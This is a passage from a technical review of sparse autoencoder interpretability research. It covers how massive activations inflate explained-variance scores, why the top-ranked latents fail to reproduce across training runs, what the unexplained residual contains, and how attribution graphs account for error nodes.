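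Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a companion post, contrasts consciously accessible thoughts with the brain circuits that adjust posture and control breathing without our noticing. This distinction fits the measurements better than a division into signal and noise, whether or not the comparison with consciousness holds. Someone who only wants to know what the model is about to report can safely ignore most of the variance in a concept vector, but that variance is needed to account for everything the model does with the concept.

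### High variance, little effect

The opposite case is a decomposition that explains a lot of variance with little bearing on behaviour. Braun and colleagues (2024) looked for such waste by training SAEs in a different way. The squared-error loss of an ordinary SAE favours latents that cover high-variance directions, whatever the model does with them. An end-to-end SAE instead minimises the change in the model's output when the reconstruction replaces the activation:

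loss = KL(original output, output with x̂) + penalty for active latents

KL measures how much two sets of predicted probabilities differ. An SAE error that leaves every prediction the same adds nothing to this loss, however long the residual is.

This would explain why an ordinary SAE had 593 latents around a high-variance direction that has almost no effect after the first position, while an end-to-end SAE with an additional target had two. Explaining the 593 latents would therefore have accounted for a lot of variance but very little behaviour. For a related reason, CLIP's zero-shot accuracy stays high even when reconstructions are poor, and a few dominant directions can inflate a variance score in the same way. Shi and colleagues similarly point out that a network does not necessarily use a feature that people can label well in words.

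An end-to-end SAE can reproduce the right output through a computation that the original model doesn't perform, and its latents then describe that substitute computation. Braun and colleagues therefore added the extra target, which also requires the activations in later layers to stay close to their original values. But that target again uses squared error, so high-variance directions in those layers regain some of their weight in the loss.

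## A 99.96 percent score that hides a third of the content

A few dominant directions can inflate a variance score, and in the middle layers of many language models one is enough. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on ten models and found that the first principal component (PC1), the direction along which activations vary most, accounted for 70 to 99.9% of the variance. An SAE that reconstructs PC1 accurately gets a high score almost regardless of how well it reconstructs the rest. PC1 also distorts rankings of latents by importance. In the worst-affected models, most of the top-ranked latents don't reappear in an SAE trained from a different random start.

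### A few enormous numbers

The cause is massive activations, which *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines as single entries of an activation vector that exceed 100 and are roughly 1,000 or more times the median entry. In Llama 2 7B, the largest is about 2,600 and the median is 0.2. A short text has at most four massive activations among some 40,000 entries. They always occur in the same two dimensions, and only at the first token and the first full stop or line break. In GPT-2 they occur only at the first token.

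Llama 2 7B relies on these four entries, but their values hardly depend on the text and so carry very little information about it. When Sun and colleagues set the entries to zero at one layer, the model's predictions collapsed, but almost nothing changed when they used the entries' average values instead.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced how these huge values arise. In one or two early blocks, usually MLPs, the output grows with the square of the input's component along a particular direction. The first token can attend only to itself, so early attention acts on it identically in every text and pushes it towards that direction. The huge values then stay in the residual stream until a block near the end cancels them by writing the opposite values. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) likewise finds that the values emerge abruptly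 in one layer and then keep a stable direction.

A head's attention weights must sum to one even when no earlier token is relevant, and the huge values give the head a place to put the excess weight. Before a head uses an activation, the model rescales it to a standard length, and a vector with a few huge entries comes out nearly the same whatever the token was. The head can learn to direct its spare attention to this nearly constant vector, which researchers call an attention sink. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes the head as then doing almost nothing, because the sink token passes on almost no content.

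Models can form sinks without such large values. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained a model with an extra normalisation step after each block, the largest value fell from 3,818 to 520. Sinks remained about as common, and the model predicted text slightly better. So the measurement problem may be smaller in other architectures.

### Why one token can hold most of the variance

Variance is an average of squared lengths, so one very long vector can outweigh a hundred ordinary ones. Let M be the squared length of the first token's activation and R the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prove that the leading direction holds at least M / (M + R) of the total squared length. If a text has 128 tokens and the first activation is 100 times as long as each of the others, this lower bound is 10,000 / 10,127, or 98.7%.

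The theorem applies to uncentred activations, but subtracting the mean barely helps here because the mean is fairly close to the ordinary tokens and far from the first token.

This concentration comes from training. In Pythia-160M, PC1 accounts for 5% of the variance at the input, more than 90% in the fourth through eighth of its twelve layers, and less after that. In untrained copies of the model, it never accounts for much more than 5%.

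### Splitting the score in two

Let v₁ be the unit vector along PC1, and let e = x − x̂ be the residual. Both the residual and the centred activation x − μ split into a part along v₁ and a part perpendicular to it. By Pythagoras, the squared lengths of the two parts add up:

‖e‖² = (v₁ · e)² + ‖e⊥‖²

Let V be the total variance and w₁ the share of it along PC1. The variance along PC1 is then w₁V, and the variance of everything else, which Delisle and Tan call content, is (1 − w₁)V. Averaging the residual's two parts and dividing by V gives

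FVU_total = (average of (v₁ · e)²) / V + (average of ‖e⊥‖²) / V

The FVU for PC1 alone is the first average divided by w₁V, and the FVU for content is the second divided by (1 − w₁)V. Substituting them gives

FVU_total = w₁ × FVU_PC1 + (1 − w₁) × FVU_content

This is exact. The reported score is a weighted average of two scores, and the weight on content is whatever share of the variance PC1 leaves over. In Delisle and Tan's SAEs, errors along PC1 make up less than 0.3% of the total error, so the first term nearly vanishes and

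FVU_content / FVU_total ≈ 1 / (1 − w₁)

For Qwen-2.5-7B, w₁ is 99.888%, so content has a weight of only 0.112%. The SAE leaves 33.0% of the content variance unexplained, but multiplying by that weight reduces this to 0.037%. The reported score is therefore 99.96% explained, which understates the content error by a factor of about 890.

An SAE that rebuilt PC1 perfectly but captured no content would still score 99.89%. Capturing two-thirds of the content raises the score by only 0.07 percentage points, to 99.96%.

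The same calculation for the other models gives smaller but still large factors:

| Model | Variance on PC1 | Reported as explained | Content unexplained | Understated by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.96% | 33.0% | 890× |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 99.56% | 14.1% | 32× |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 99.17% | 25.5% | 31× |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 99.14% | 22.7% | 26× |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5% | 98.72% | 28.4% | 22× |
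| Pythia-160M | 93.1% | 98.97% | 14.9% | 14× |
| Pythia-70M | 81.9% | 97.96% | 11.3% | 5.5× |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 95.33% | 20.8% | 4.5× |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 93.33% | 21.7% | 3.3× |

The reported total score understates how much content is lost and also ranks the SAEs in the wrong order. Qwen's SAE has the best total score of the nine but the worst content score, while Gemma-2-9B's has the worst total score and an average content score. Comparing total scores is safer among SAEs trained on the same activations, because they share the same w₁.

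### Released dictionaries

Delisle and Tan trained these small SAEs on Wikipedia text cut to 128 tokens, so they also tested dictionaries that other groups had released. In *Gemma Scope 2*, the content error is typically about 2.1 times the total error. For example, one SAE at a middle layer of Gemma 3 1B leaves 12% of the total variance and 27% of the content variance unexplained.

For the original *Gemma Scope*, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs, the median ratios are only 1.02 to 1.05, although the ratio reaches 1.56 at one layer of Gemma-2-9B. Preprocessing explains much of why these ratios are low. OpenAI's SAEs first rescale every activation to the same length, so no token can dominate. When Delisle and Tan scored the same GPT-2 dictionary on activations that had not been rescaled, its ratio rose from 1.03 to 10.9.

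Qwen Scope has a median ratio of 98.8, but the test is unfair because its developers removed extreme activations before training. Without those activations, about 0.8% of the total, the ratio is about 1.03 at the early and middle layers.

The length of the test texts also matters, since each text has only one first token. A released SAE for Pythia-160M explains 97.6% of the variance on texts of 128 tokens and 88.1% on texts of 2,049. Its content error is slightly lower on the long texts (17.8% versus 19.4%). A gap of nearly ten points in explained variance between two papers could therefore come from text length alone.

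### Important latents that don't come back

To find which latents matter, researchers often set each one to zero in the reconstruction and measure how much the model's loss rises. They then show the latents with the largest effect in a figure or circuit diagram. One would expect these latents to be the most reproducible, because the model's behaviour depends on them.

Delisle and Tan found the opposite. They trained several SAEs per model from different random seeds and counted a latent as matched if its decoder direction had a cosine of at least 0.7 with one from another run. In GPT-2, about 47 of the 50 most important latents had no match, compared with about 27 of 50 chosen at random. Across the five most affected models (GPT-2, Qwen-2.5-7B and three sizes of Pythia), 43.5 to 48 of the top 50 had no match, compared with 19 to 27 of a random 50.

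In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and found that removing latents that recur in nearly every run did far more damage than removing four times as many that almost never recur. This seems to contradict Delisle and Tan's result, but the latents responsible for that result are only about 1% of the dictionary, and Gerasimov and colleagues removed random samples from each group. Over all latents, Delisle and Tan also found that more important ones were slightly more reproducible, with rank correlations of 0.11 to 0.19. The relationship reverses only among the top-ranked latents, which are the ones people publish.

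### How latents tile one direction

Most of the unmatched latents point partly along PC1. Alignment here is the squared cosine between a latent's decoder direction and PC1. Latents with alignment below 0.01 recur at the normal rate, but those from about 0.01 or 0.03 up to 0.6 almost never recur. Delisle and Tan call this second group tiles because together they cover PC1. Each model has between 38 and 106 tiles.

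Two tiles are enough to show how this works. Let v be PC1, let u be any unit vector perpendicular to it, and let the two decoder directions be

d₊ = cos θ · v + sin θ · u

d₋ = cos θ · v − sin θ · u

If each latent has a weight of a / (2 cos θ), together they perfectly reconstruct a vector of length a along PC1, because the parts along v add up to a and the parts along u cancel. This works for every choice of u and every angle below 90 degrees. A TopK SAE limits only the number of active latents, so if it has spare terms, its training loss is the same for all of these solutions, and each run finds a different one.

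Now remove one of the two. The reconstruction loses half of its length along PC1, and the other latent's part along u no longer has anything to cancel it. The squared error is

a² / (4 cos² θ)

With an alignment of 0.04, removing one latent gives an error of 6.25a². Removing both gives an error of only a², because their parts along u cancel. Removing one latent can therefore do several times as much damage as losing the whole signal, and most of the error lies along u, a direction the signal never contained.

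Experiments on Qwen match this account well. Removing the top 50 latents one at a time raises the loss by a total of 5.5. Removing only their parts perpendicular to PC1 gives a total of 5.1, and removing only their parts along PC1 gives 0.3. When Delisle and Tan removed these parts from all 50 latents at once, removing the perpendicular parts raised the loss by 2.0 and removing the parts along PC1 raised it by 4.4. Together, these latents matter mainly because they rebuild PC1, an effect that removing them one at a time doesn't reveal.

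Some dictionaries cover a line more neatly, with two opposite latents, one for each end. They need both because an SAE can't use negative weights. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) found such a pair for PC1 in *Gemma Scope*, with cosines to PC1 above 0.75 in absolute value.

If the freedom in the training loss is the cause, removing it should help. Tiles need larger weights than a latent that points straight along PC1, so Delisle and Tan added a small penalty on the sum of the weights. In GPT-2, the shared part of the top 50 rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, while reconstruction and the number of active latents changed by less than 1%. The number of partly aligned latents rose from 65 to about 1,300, although the two-tile example suggests that a single aligned latent would replace them. They still made up 73% of the top 50. The penalty mainly made the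 partly aligned latents more consistent across runs.

### Stories about one training run

A description of a model built from its top-ranked latents may therefore be specific to one run of the SAE. In a test on GPT-2, one language model wrote labels for latents and another used the labels to predict when the latents fire. The predictions scored 0.47 for the 100 most important latents, no better than chance (0.5), and 0.75 for random latents. When the two language models swapped roles, the gap was much smaller, with 0.67 for the important latents and 0.71 for the random ones.

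The problem's severity depends on how one measures importance. Setting a latent to zero on a token where it normally fires is a drastic change. When Delisle and Tan instead replaced its value with another typical value for that latent, 83% of GPT-2's top 50 recurred with no other correction, but only 27.5% of Pythia-1.4B's did. Leaving the first token out of the ranking raised GPT-2's figure from 5.5% to 70%, again with the same SAEs.

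Leaving out the first token doesn't work for every model. It lowers PC1's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but in Qwen-2.5-7B the share stays at 99.7%.

### Taking PC1 out

The proposed fix, which Delisle and Tan call bypass, has three steps:

1. Compute PC1 from a sample of activations.
2. Subtract each activation's component along PC1, and train the SAE on what remains.
3. When using the SAE, add the exact component back to the reconstruction, so that the model keeps the signal its attention sinks need.

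For an existing SAE, one can instead drop every latent with an alignment of 0.01 or more from the ranking. This excludes at most 4% of the latents and requires no training. Both methods make the top 50 far more reproducible:

| Model | Top 50 shared, standard | Aligned latents dropped | Bypass |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 5.5% | 77.5% | 73.0% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 6.0% | 90.0% | 92.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 6.0% | 95.0% | 99.5% |
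| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.5% | 90.5% | 94.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 87.0% | 96.0% | 93.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 92.0% | 92.0% | 94.5% |

Each of the new top latents has a much smaller effect on its own. In GPT-2, removing one raises the loss by an average of 0.013, compared with 0.097 for the old ones. But the new ones are more useful for editing the model's behavior. Delisle and Tan tried to switch a model's choice between "is" and "are" by editing five latents from the top 50. With the standard ranking, this never worked in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen. After they dropped the aligned latents, it worked in 9%, 32% and 4% of cases, respectively.

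Bypass also improves the reconstruction, but only Qwen gains much. Its unexplained content falls from 33.0% to 21.8%, and the damage to the model's predictions falls by 44%. In the other models, content error falls by 0.8 to 4.9% of its previous value. The gain comes partly from freeing terms, because on tokens with massive activations, a standard SAE uses about 63 of its 64 terms on latents aligned with PC1. Bypass stores one extra number per token, but Qwen keeps nearly all of its gain when the SAE gets one term fewer to compensate.

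Total explained variance can fall even when the content error improves. On Qwen, Delisle and Tan also tried whitening, which rescales the activations so that all major directions have similar variance. Whitening reduced the content error by 39%, slightly more than bypass did, but raised the total error to 2.4 times that of the standard SAE.

Where PC1 is less dominant, reproducibility needs little improvement. Both Gemma 2 models already had reproducible top latents. In the last layer of Pythia-1.4B, where PC1 holds only 11% of the variance, 96% of the top 50 latents recurred without bypass and 92% with it. SAEs trained with a penalty on the sum of the weights, an older design than TopK, shared 95 to 100% of their top 50 in every model tested. For Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, bypass made the labels of the top latents less accurate.

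Bypass also does not make the dictionary as a whole reproducible. With or without bypass, between 44% and 68% of all latents have a match in another run. Gerasimov and colleagues offer a partial explanation, which resembles tiling on a larger scale. The latents that do not recur in GPT-2 still span much the same subspace in every run, but each SAE divides that subspace differently.

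## What the unexplained part of an activation contains

With PC1 set aside, the SAEs that Delisle and Tan trained left between 11% and 33% of the variance unexplained. An account of the model can ignore this residual if it is noise, but if it contains features that the dictionary lacks, any account built from the latents omits something the model may use. Researchers call the residual the "dark matter" of SAEs. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2025) looked for structure in it by trying to predict it in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*.

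### Predicting the residual

Engels and colleagues used released SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and about 247,000 activations from 300 texts. They skipped the first 200 tokens of each text because SAEs reconstruct early tokens more easily. This also removes the enormous first-token activations that inflate other scores. They then fitted two linear regressions from the activation x to the residual e = x − x̂:

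‖e‖² ≈ a · x + constant

e ≈ Bx + constant

The first regression predicts only the residual's size. It explained 70 to 95% of the variation on activations not used in the fit. Simpler predictors, such as the token's identity, the number of active latents and the length of the activation, did much worse except in the first few layers.

The second regression, which predicts the whole residual vector, explained 15 to 72% of it, with lower scores for wider dictionaries and for SAEs with more active latents. Engels and colleagues summarise this as about half of the residual. Shi and colleagues point out that the score averages over the vector's coordinates, so a coordinate with little variance counts as much as one with a lot. The score therefore isn't necessarily the share of the residual's total variance that the regression explains.

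The regression could have scored well just by correcting shrinkage, the tendency of some SAEs to give weights that are too small. The reconstructions were indeed about 10% shorter than the activations. But a prediction that only undid shrinkage would point in nearly the same direction as the activation, and the actual cosine was about 0.5. (A shorter reconstruction isn't a fault in itself, since any least-squares fit that leaves a residual is shorter than its target.)

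The residual can be predictable without being meaningful. If some dimensions of the activation held pure noise and the SAE didn't reconstruct them, the residual would be noise, but a linear map could still predict it perfectly by copying those dimensions.

### Linear and nonlinear error

Engels and colleagues call the predictable part Bx the linear error and the rest the nonlinear error. To interpret the split, they assume that an activation is a sparse sum of features plus a dense part that no short sum can capture. The residual then has three sources:

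- features that the dictionary lacks
- the dense part
- errors that the SAE introduces, such as a wrong weight on a latent.

A linear map can recover missing features and the dense part if they have their own directions, because both are parts of the activation. It should mostly fail to recover the errors that the nonlinear encoder introduces.

They checked this using an SAE's own reconstructions as artificial activations, so that the true features were known. They added noise to these activations to simulate the dense part, and noise to their reconstructions to simulate introduced errors. The method's estimates had correlations of 0.98 and 0.90, respectively, with the amounts added. But the method didn't work as expected when they built the artificial activations from random directions instead. Missing features that overlap with learned ones can also end up in the nonlinear error, so it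 is safer to treat that error as an upper bound on what the SAE introduces.

The linear and nonlinear errors behave somewhat differently. A new SAE trained on the linear error left 54% of its variance unexplained, compared with 59% for one trained on the nonlinear error. The first SAE's latents were also about five percentage points more interpretable in an automated test. These gaps are small, and the second SAE still explained 41% of the variance in an error that supposedly contains no features. This may be because a wrong weight on a latent leaves an error along that latent's decoder direction, which a new SAE could learn.

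Engels and colleagues also added each part of the error back to the reconstruction while the model ran. Each reduced the damage to the model's predictions roughly in proportion to its size, though the linear part may have reduced it slightly more than that. So both parts contain information the model uses.

### How the residual shrinks with width

For SAEs with about 60 active latents at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues fitted the unexplained share as a function of the number of latents W:

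FVU = 0.186 + 2.708 × W^(−0.317)

This gives an unexplained fraction of about 0.31 for 16,384 latents and 0.22 for about a million. A dictionary 64 times as large therefore removes less than a third of the residual. The second term halves only when the dictionary grows ninefold, so reducing the unexplained fraction to 0.20 would take about 16 million latents.

The nonlinear error stayed at about 12.2% of the variance at all widths, and only the linear error fell as width increased. Engels and colleagues infer that the part of the error that shrinks consists of features that larger dictionaries learn. A small SAE's error on a token is also a good predictor of a large SAE's error on it, so the same tokens remain difficult.

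They then tried to reduce the nonlinear error by replacing the encoder with gradient pursuit, keeping the dictionaries and the number of terms. They report a drop of 3 to 5% in the total unexplained variance, but hardly any in the nonlinear error. The new curve was

FVU = 0.136 + 2.342 × W^(−0.272)

with a nonlinear error of about 11.7%. The two curves divide the variance as follows, where "missing features" is the term that shrinks with width:

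| Encoder and width | Total unexplained | Missing features | Other linear error | Nonlinear error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE, 16,384 | 31.1% | 12.5% | 6.4% | 12.2% |
| SAE, 1,048,576 | 21.9% | 3.3% | 6.4% | 12.2% |
| SAE, extrapolated limit | 18.6% | 0% | 6.4% | 12.2% |
| Pursuit, 16,384 | 30.3% | 16.7% | 1.9% | 11.7% |
| Pursuit, 1,048,576 | 19.0% | 5.4% | 1.9% | 11.7% |
| Pursuit, extrapolated limit | 13.6% | 0% | 1.9% | 11.7% |

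Only the nonlinear error in the breakdown is stable under pursuit. The share assigned to missing features at 16,384 latents rises from 12.5% to 16.7%, even though pursuit can't change which features a dictionary lacks. The linear error that is supposed to remain at any width falls from 6.4% to 1.9%. Both estimates depend on where the fitted curve levels off, so they are much less certain than the totals.

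### Why the floor is not a proven limit

The first curve levels off at 18.6% unexplained, but that floor is an extrapolation beyond the largest dictionary measured, which had about a million latents. The second curve's floor is five points lower, a larger gap than the one between the curves' totals at either end of the measured range. The floor also applies to sums of about 60 terms, and the nonlinear error falls when SAEs use more. In some other layers, this error also falls somewhat as dictionaries get wider. Shi and colleagues therefore describe such a constant as a property of the fit, which doesn't prove that every method must leave that much error.

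An apparent floor in the error could also be a very slow decline. Shi and colleagues describe a test by Gao and colleagues at OpenAI, who trained SAEs on Gaussian noise. The error scaled as dictionary width to the power −0.04, compared with −0.26 for activations from GPT-2 small. Halving the error therefore requires a dictionary about 14 times as large for the GPT-2 small activations and about 33 million times as large for the noise. If activations contain a noise-like part, its contribution to the error would look nearly constant over any range of widths that researchers can practically train.

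In theory, the decline need not stop. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, notes that a sufficiently wide dictionary can be optimal with one latent for every activation in the data. Such a dictionary would explain nothing, but its residuals would depend only on the penalty for active latents. In practice, the obstacle is that the residual shrinks slowly at usable sizes.

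Engels and colleagues found that a small part of the SAE error at layer 20 can be predicted from the SAE reconstructions of the components that feed into it. Each component's reconstruction predicted 4 to 14% of the nonlinear error and 6 to 10% of the total error. They suggest that this could help circuit analysis, where the error is represented by error nodes.

### How a sparse sum loses real signal

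The unexplained part of an activation includes rare features that the dictionary doesn't represent. A latent that fires once in a million tokens barely reduces total reconstruction error, so a limited dictionary reduces error more by representing common features. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) recounts that Claude 3 Sonnet can list all of London's boroughs, but Anthropic found features for only about 60% of them in an SAE with 34 million latents. Some latents also never fire, so the usable dictionary is smaller than its stated size.

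An SAE may do better by leaving out a feature that is active on most inputs. Such a feature would often reduce the error, but it would take up one of the few available terms each time.

Features can also be curved. Shi and colleagues describe a model that represents the number of characters in a line as a position along a curve, which a dictionary can only cover with many local directions. On a circle, for instance, four evenly spaced directions with one active at a time leave an average of 18% of the squared length unexplained. Eight leave 5% and twelve leave 2%. Curvature alone therefore doesn't set a permanent lower limit on the error, but reducing the error takes more latents. In tests on Llama 3.1 8B, five SAE designs needed far more latents to cover curved structures than the number of dimensions those structures occupy.

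Shrinkage comes from the penalty that some SAEs put on the sum of the weights. If the directions are perpendicular and the penalty is λ per unit of weight, the best solution subtracts λ/2 from each positive weight and sets any weight smaller than λ/2 to zero. Shrinkage probably explains little of the residual in current SAEs, which mostly use other penalties. O'Neill and colleagues found almost no shrinkage in *Gemma Scope*.

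### Variation spread over many directions

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, prove how poorly a sum of a few terms approximates a signal spread evenly over many directions. They assume that when a model reasons step by step in text, its activations contain a stable cue, such as the word "wait", and a varied part that reflects the many ways to word and order an argument. The cue lies along one direction, and the varied part is Gaussian and spread evenly over n others. They also assume that the dictionary contains exactly these directions, so any loss comes from sparsity alone.

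If the code keeps the K largest terms, the expected share of the varied part that it captures is at most

(K / n) × (2 ln(2n) + 2)

With 20 terms and 1,000 directions, this bound is 34%, but a direct calculation gives about 14%. If the cue is as long as the whole varied part, it is about 30 times as large as a typical coordinate of the varied part, so the code almost always keeps it. The description then contains all of the cue and about a seventh of everything else.

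A penalty on the sum of the weights can be even harsher. If the varied part has overall size b, the share captured is at most

√(2/π) × exp(−u²/2) / u, where u = λ√n / (2b)

With a penalty of λ = 0.1b, the limit is 14% for 1,000 directions and 0.2% for 4,000. The varied part is equally large in both cases, but with 4,000 directions most of its coordinates are too small to justify the penalty. A larger dictionary wouldn't help much, because Gaussian variation has no preferred directions to learn, and Fletcher and colleagues' limit for noise applies to it.

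Real activations are not spread so evenly, and Ma and colleagues analyse only the choice of terms, not the training of an SAE. They use the theory to motivate experiments, in which 45 to 90% of the latents that seemed to track reasoning also responded when a few associated tokens were inserted into text without any reasoning. They leave open the possibility that SAEs can represent reasoning, since the relevant information could be spread over many latents.

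### What an optimal dictionary can leave out

Dorrell approaches the problem from the other side and asks which features can be missing from a dictionary that no small change would improve. Let a missing feature have direction u and strength s, measured from its mean, with variance σ². Let w be the unit decoder direction of any latent in the dictionary. The feature can stay in the residual only if −w · u lies between these two values:

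λ × (lowest s while the latent is off) / σ²

λ × (highest s while the latent is off) / σ²

A latent whose direction overlaps with the missing feature could reduce the error by partly tracking that feature. But its weight can't go below zero, so to track a feature that falls while the latent is off, the latent would first have to be active on more inputs, which would increase the penalty.

For a feature that switches between +m and −m independently of the latent, the condition for omitting it is that the cosine between its direction and the latent's is at most λ/m in absolute value. The dictionary can therefore omit a weak feature, with m below λ, at any angle, but can omit a strong one only if it is nearly perpendicular to every latent. Raising the penalty λ lets the dictionary omit more.

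Hierarchies are different. "Labrador" is never present when "dog" is off, so s has only one value when "dog" is off. The two limits are then equal, and the condition holds for only one value of the cosine. An optimal dictionary with a "dog" latent therefore almost always has to mix some of the Labrador direction into it, however different the two directions are. The omission distorts a named latent, and this distortion can't be detected from the size of the residual.

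If real SAEs come close to this ideal, their residuals should mainly hold features that vary independently of the named latents. Dorrell tested GPT-2 SAEs trained on web text and found the clearest violations on computer code, in latents that respond to blank space in code but to formatting in ordinary text. This suggests that the dictionaries lack structure that matters for code. The theory's conditions are necessary but not sufficient, and it leaves out the encoder and covers only a penalty on the sum of the weights.

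### How strongly the model reacts to the errors

SAEs are trained to minimise the distance between an activation and its reconstruction. In 2024, Wes Gurnee found that replacing GPT-2's activations with SAE reconstructions changed the model's predictions significantly more than replacing them with random points equally far from the originals. Gurnee therefore called the SAE errors "pathological".

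Daniel Lee and Stefan Heimersheim repeated the comparison in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) and found the same difference when they used Gurnee's kind of random directions, which treat every dimension alike. Random directions that match how real activations vary, and directions based on real activations, generally had effects closer to that of the SAE error. At layer 6, the matched random directions changed the predictions about as much as the SAE error did, but the results varied considerably between layers. Engels and colleagues say the difference disappeared with a better baseline, which somewhat overstates these results.

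The likely explanation is that activations vary little in most directions, so training has done little to make the model sensitive to those directions. A random error falls mostly in them, while an SAE error falls where activations differ from one another. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) likewise finds the model more sensitive to changes towards real activations than to random changes. It also finds that real activations can't be explained as just "bags of SAE latents". Small changes to a real activation have little effect on the output up to a point, but artificial activations built from latents lacked this stability, even when their statistics were realistic.

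The later results make SAE errors look less strange, but the errors can still hurt the model's performance. If an SAE error is like a real difference between two activations, dropping the residual changes the input to later layers in ways that affect their output. The damage can be large even with a huge dictionary. O'Neill and colleagues cite a test in which OpenAI inserted an SAE with 16 million latents into GPT-4, which raised the model's loss to that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

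### Recovering part of the residual with a specialised dictionary

If the residual contains rare features, a dictionary of the same size trained on fewer subjects should recover some of them. O'Neill and colleagues tested this by training SAEs on 195,000 medical questions and answers, again at layer 20 of the two Gemma 2 models. They compared these SAEs with *Gemma Scope* SAEs of the same sizes, which Google trained on broad text.

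The medical SAEs explained about 15 to 20% more of the variance and did less damage to the model's predictions. Their latents included "infectious mononucleosis" and "taste sensations", while the *Gemma Scope* examples included the word "often" and the articles "a" and "an". Linear regression also predicted less of the medical SAEs' residuals. Together, these results are good evidence that what a general dictionary omits includes learnable features. The comparison favours the medical SAEs because they were trained on medical text, and it doesn't show that they would do as well on other text.

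O'Neill and colleagues' measurements don't support their conclusion that dictionaries of reasonable size can learn all the features a subject requires. They report a higher nonlinear error for the medical SAEs than for *Gemma Scope*, and their formula expresses this error as a share of the activation's variance, not of the residual. On that measure, specialising the dictionary reduced linear error but increased nonlinear error.

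## Attribution graphs and the influence that pruning removes

An attribution graph follows a model's computation through all its layers, so there is a residual at every layer and token, and an error in an early layer can affect everything after it. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic builds these graphs. The dictionary fails to reproduce some of the computation, pruning then removes most of the graph, and the diagram in the paper shows a hand-picked part of what remains. The paper scores the first two losses but not the third.

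### Replacing the MLPs

An SAE rebuilds an activation but gives no account of how the network computed it. A transcoder is a sparse dictionary that takes an MLP's input and predicts its output, so it can stand in for the MLP. Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), in which a latent reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. With x^ℓ as the residual stream at layer ℓ and ŷ^ℓ as the predicted MLP output:

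a^ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc^ℓ x^ℓ)

ŷ^ℓ = W_dec^(1→ℓ) a^1 + W_dec^(2→ℓ) a^2 + … + W_dec^(ℓ→ℓ) a^ℓ

Training minimises the squared error, summed over all layers, plus a penalty for active latents. Ameisen and colleagues call the latents features. Their largest CLT for 18L, an 18-layer research model, has 10 million latents, an average of 88 active per token, and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million latents, 235 active per token and an error of 21.7%.

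Replacing every MLP with the CLT gives a replacement model. Ameisen and colleagues tested the replacement model for 18L on prompts where 18L's top prediction was right but its confidence was below 80%. The replacement model predicted the same next token as 18L half the time. Its errors build up because each layer receives input changed by earlier errors.

To study a single prompt, they therefore build a local replacement model. They record the CLT's error at each layer and token and add it back as a constant. They freeze the attention patterns and the factors that rescale activations at their values from the original run. The output then matches the original model's exactly, but only because the added errors supply whatever the CLT fails to reconstruct.

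### Edges that add up

With attention and rescaling frozen, everything between one latent's output and another latent's input is linear. Each edge in the graph is therefore a simple product:

edge from s to t = a_s × w(s→t)

Here a_s is the activation of the source, and w(s→t) adds up all the direct routes from the source's decoder directions to the target's encoder, through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. The target's pre-activation, which is its value before the threshold, is the sum of its incoming edges:

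h_t = sum over all s of a_s × w(s→t)

The sources are other latents, the prompt's token vectors, and the recorded errors, which appear in the graph as error nodes. The final targets are the logits, the scores the model gives to possible next tokens.

An error node has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so nobody can trace influence back past it. In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku refuses a request, written in scrambled spelling, for password-stealing code. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, so the graph shows latents related to refusal but not what activated them.

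### Two scores for the missing influence

To measure how much of the output depends on errors, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and divide each node's incoming edges by their sum. The resulting matrix A contains each source's share of each target's direct input. A² contains the shares that pass through one intermediate node, A³ those that pass through two, and so on. The influence matrix adds them all up:

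B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)^(−1) − I

Two scores summarise the result. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, write out their definitions for one output token:

- The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that starts at the prompt's tokens and passes only through latents. The rest starts at error nodes.
- The completeness score is the average share of a node's direct input that doesn't come from error nodes. The average covers the latents and the output. Each latent's weight is its influence on the output, and the output itself has a weight of one.

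Suppose the output gets 70% of its input from a latent, 10% directly from a token and 20% from an error node. The latent gets 80% of its own input from the token and 20% from another error node. Both the output and the latent get 80% of their input from non-error nodes, so completeness is 0.80. Replacement is only 0.10 + 0.70 × 0.80 = 0.66, because 20% of what the latent passes on came from an error node.

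Taking absolute values hides cancellation. If a latent receives +5 and −5 from two other latents and +1 from an error node, its pre-activation is 1, and the error node accounts for all of it. With absolute values, the two other latents supply 10 of the 11 units of input, so the receiving latent counts as 91% explained.

### How the losses compound

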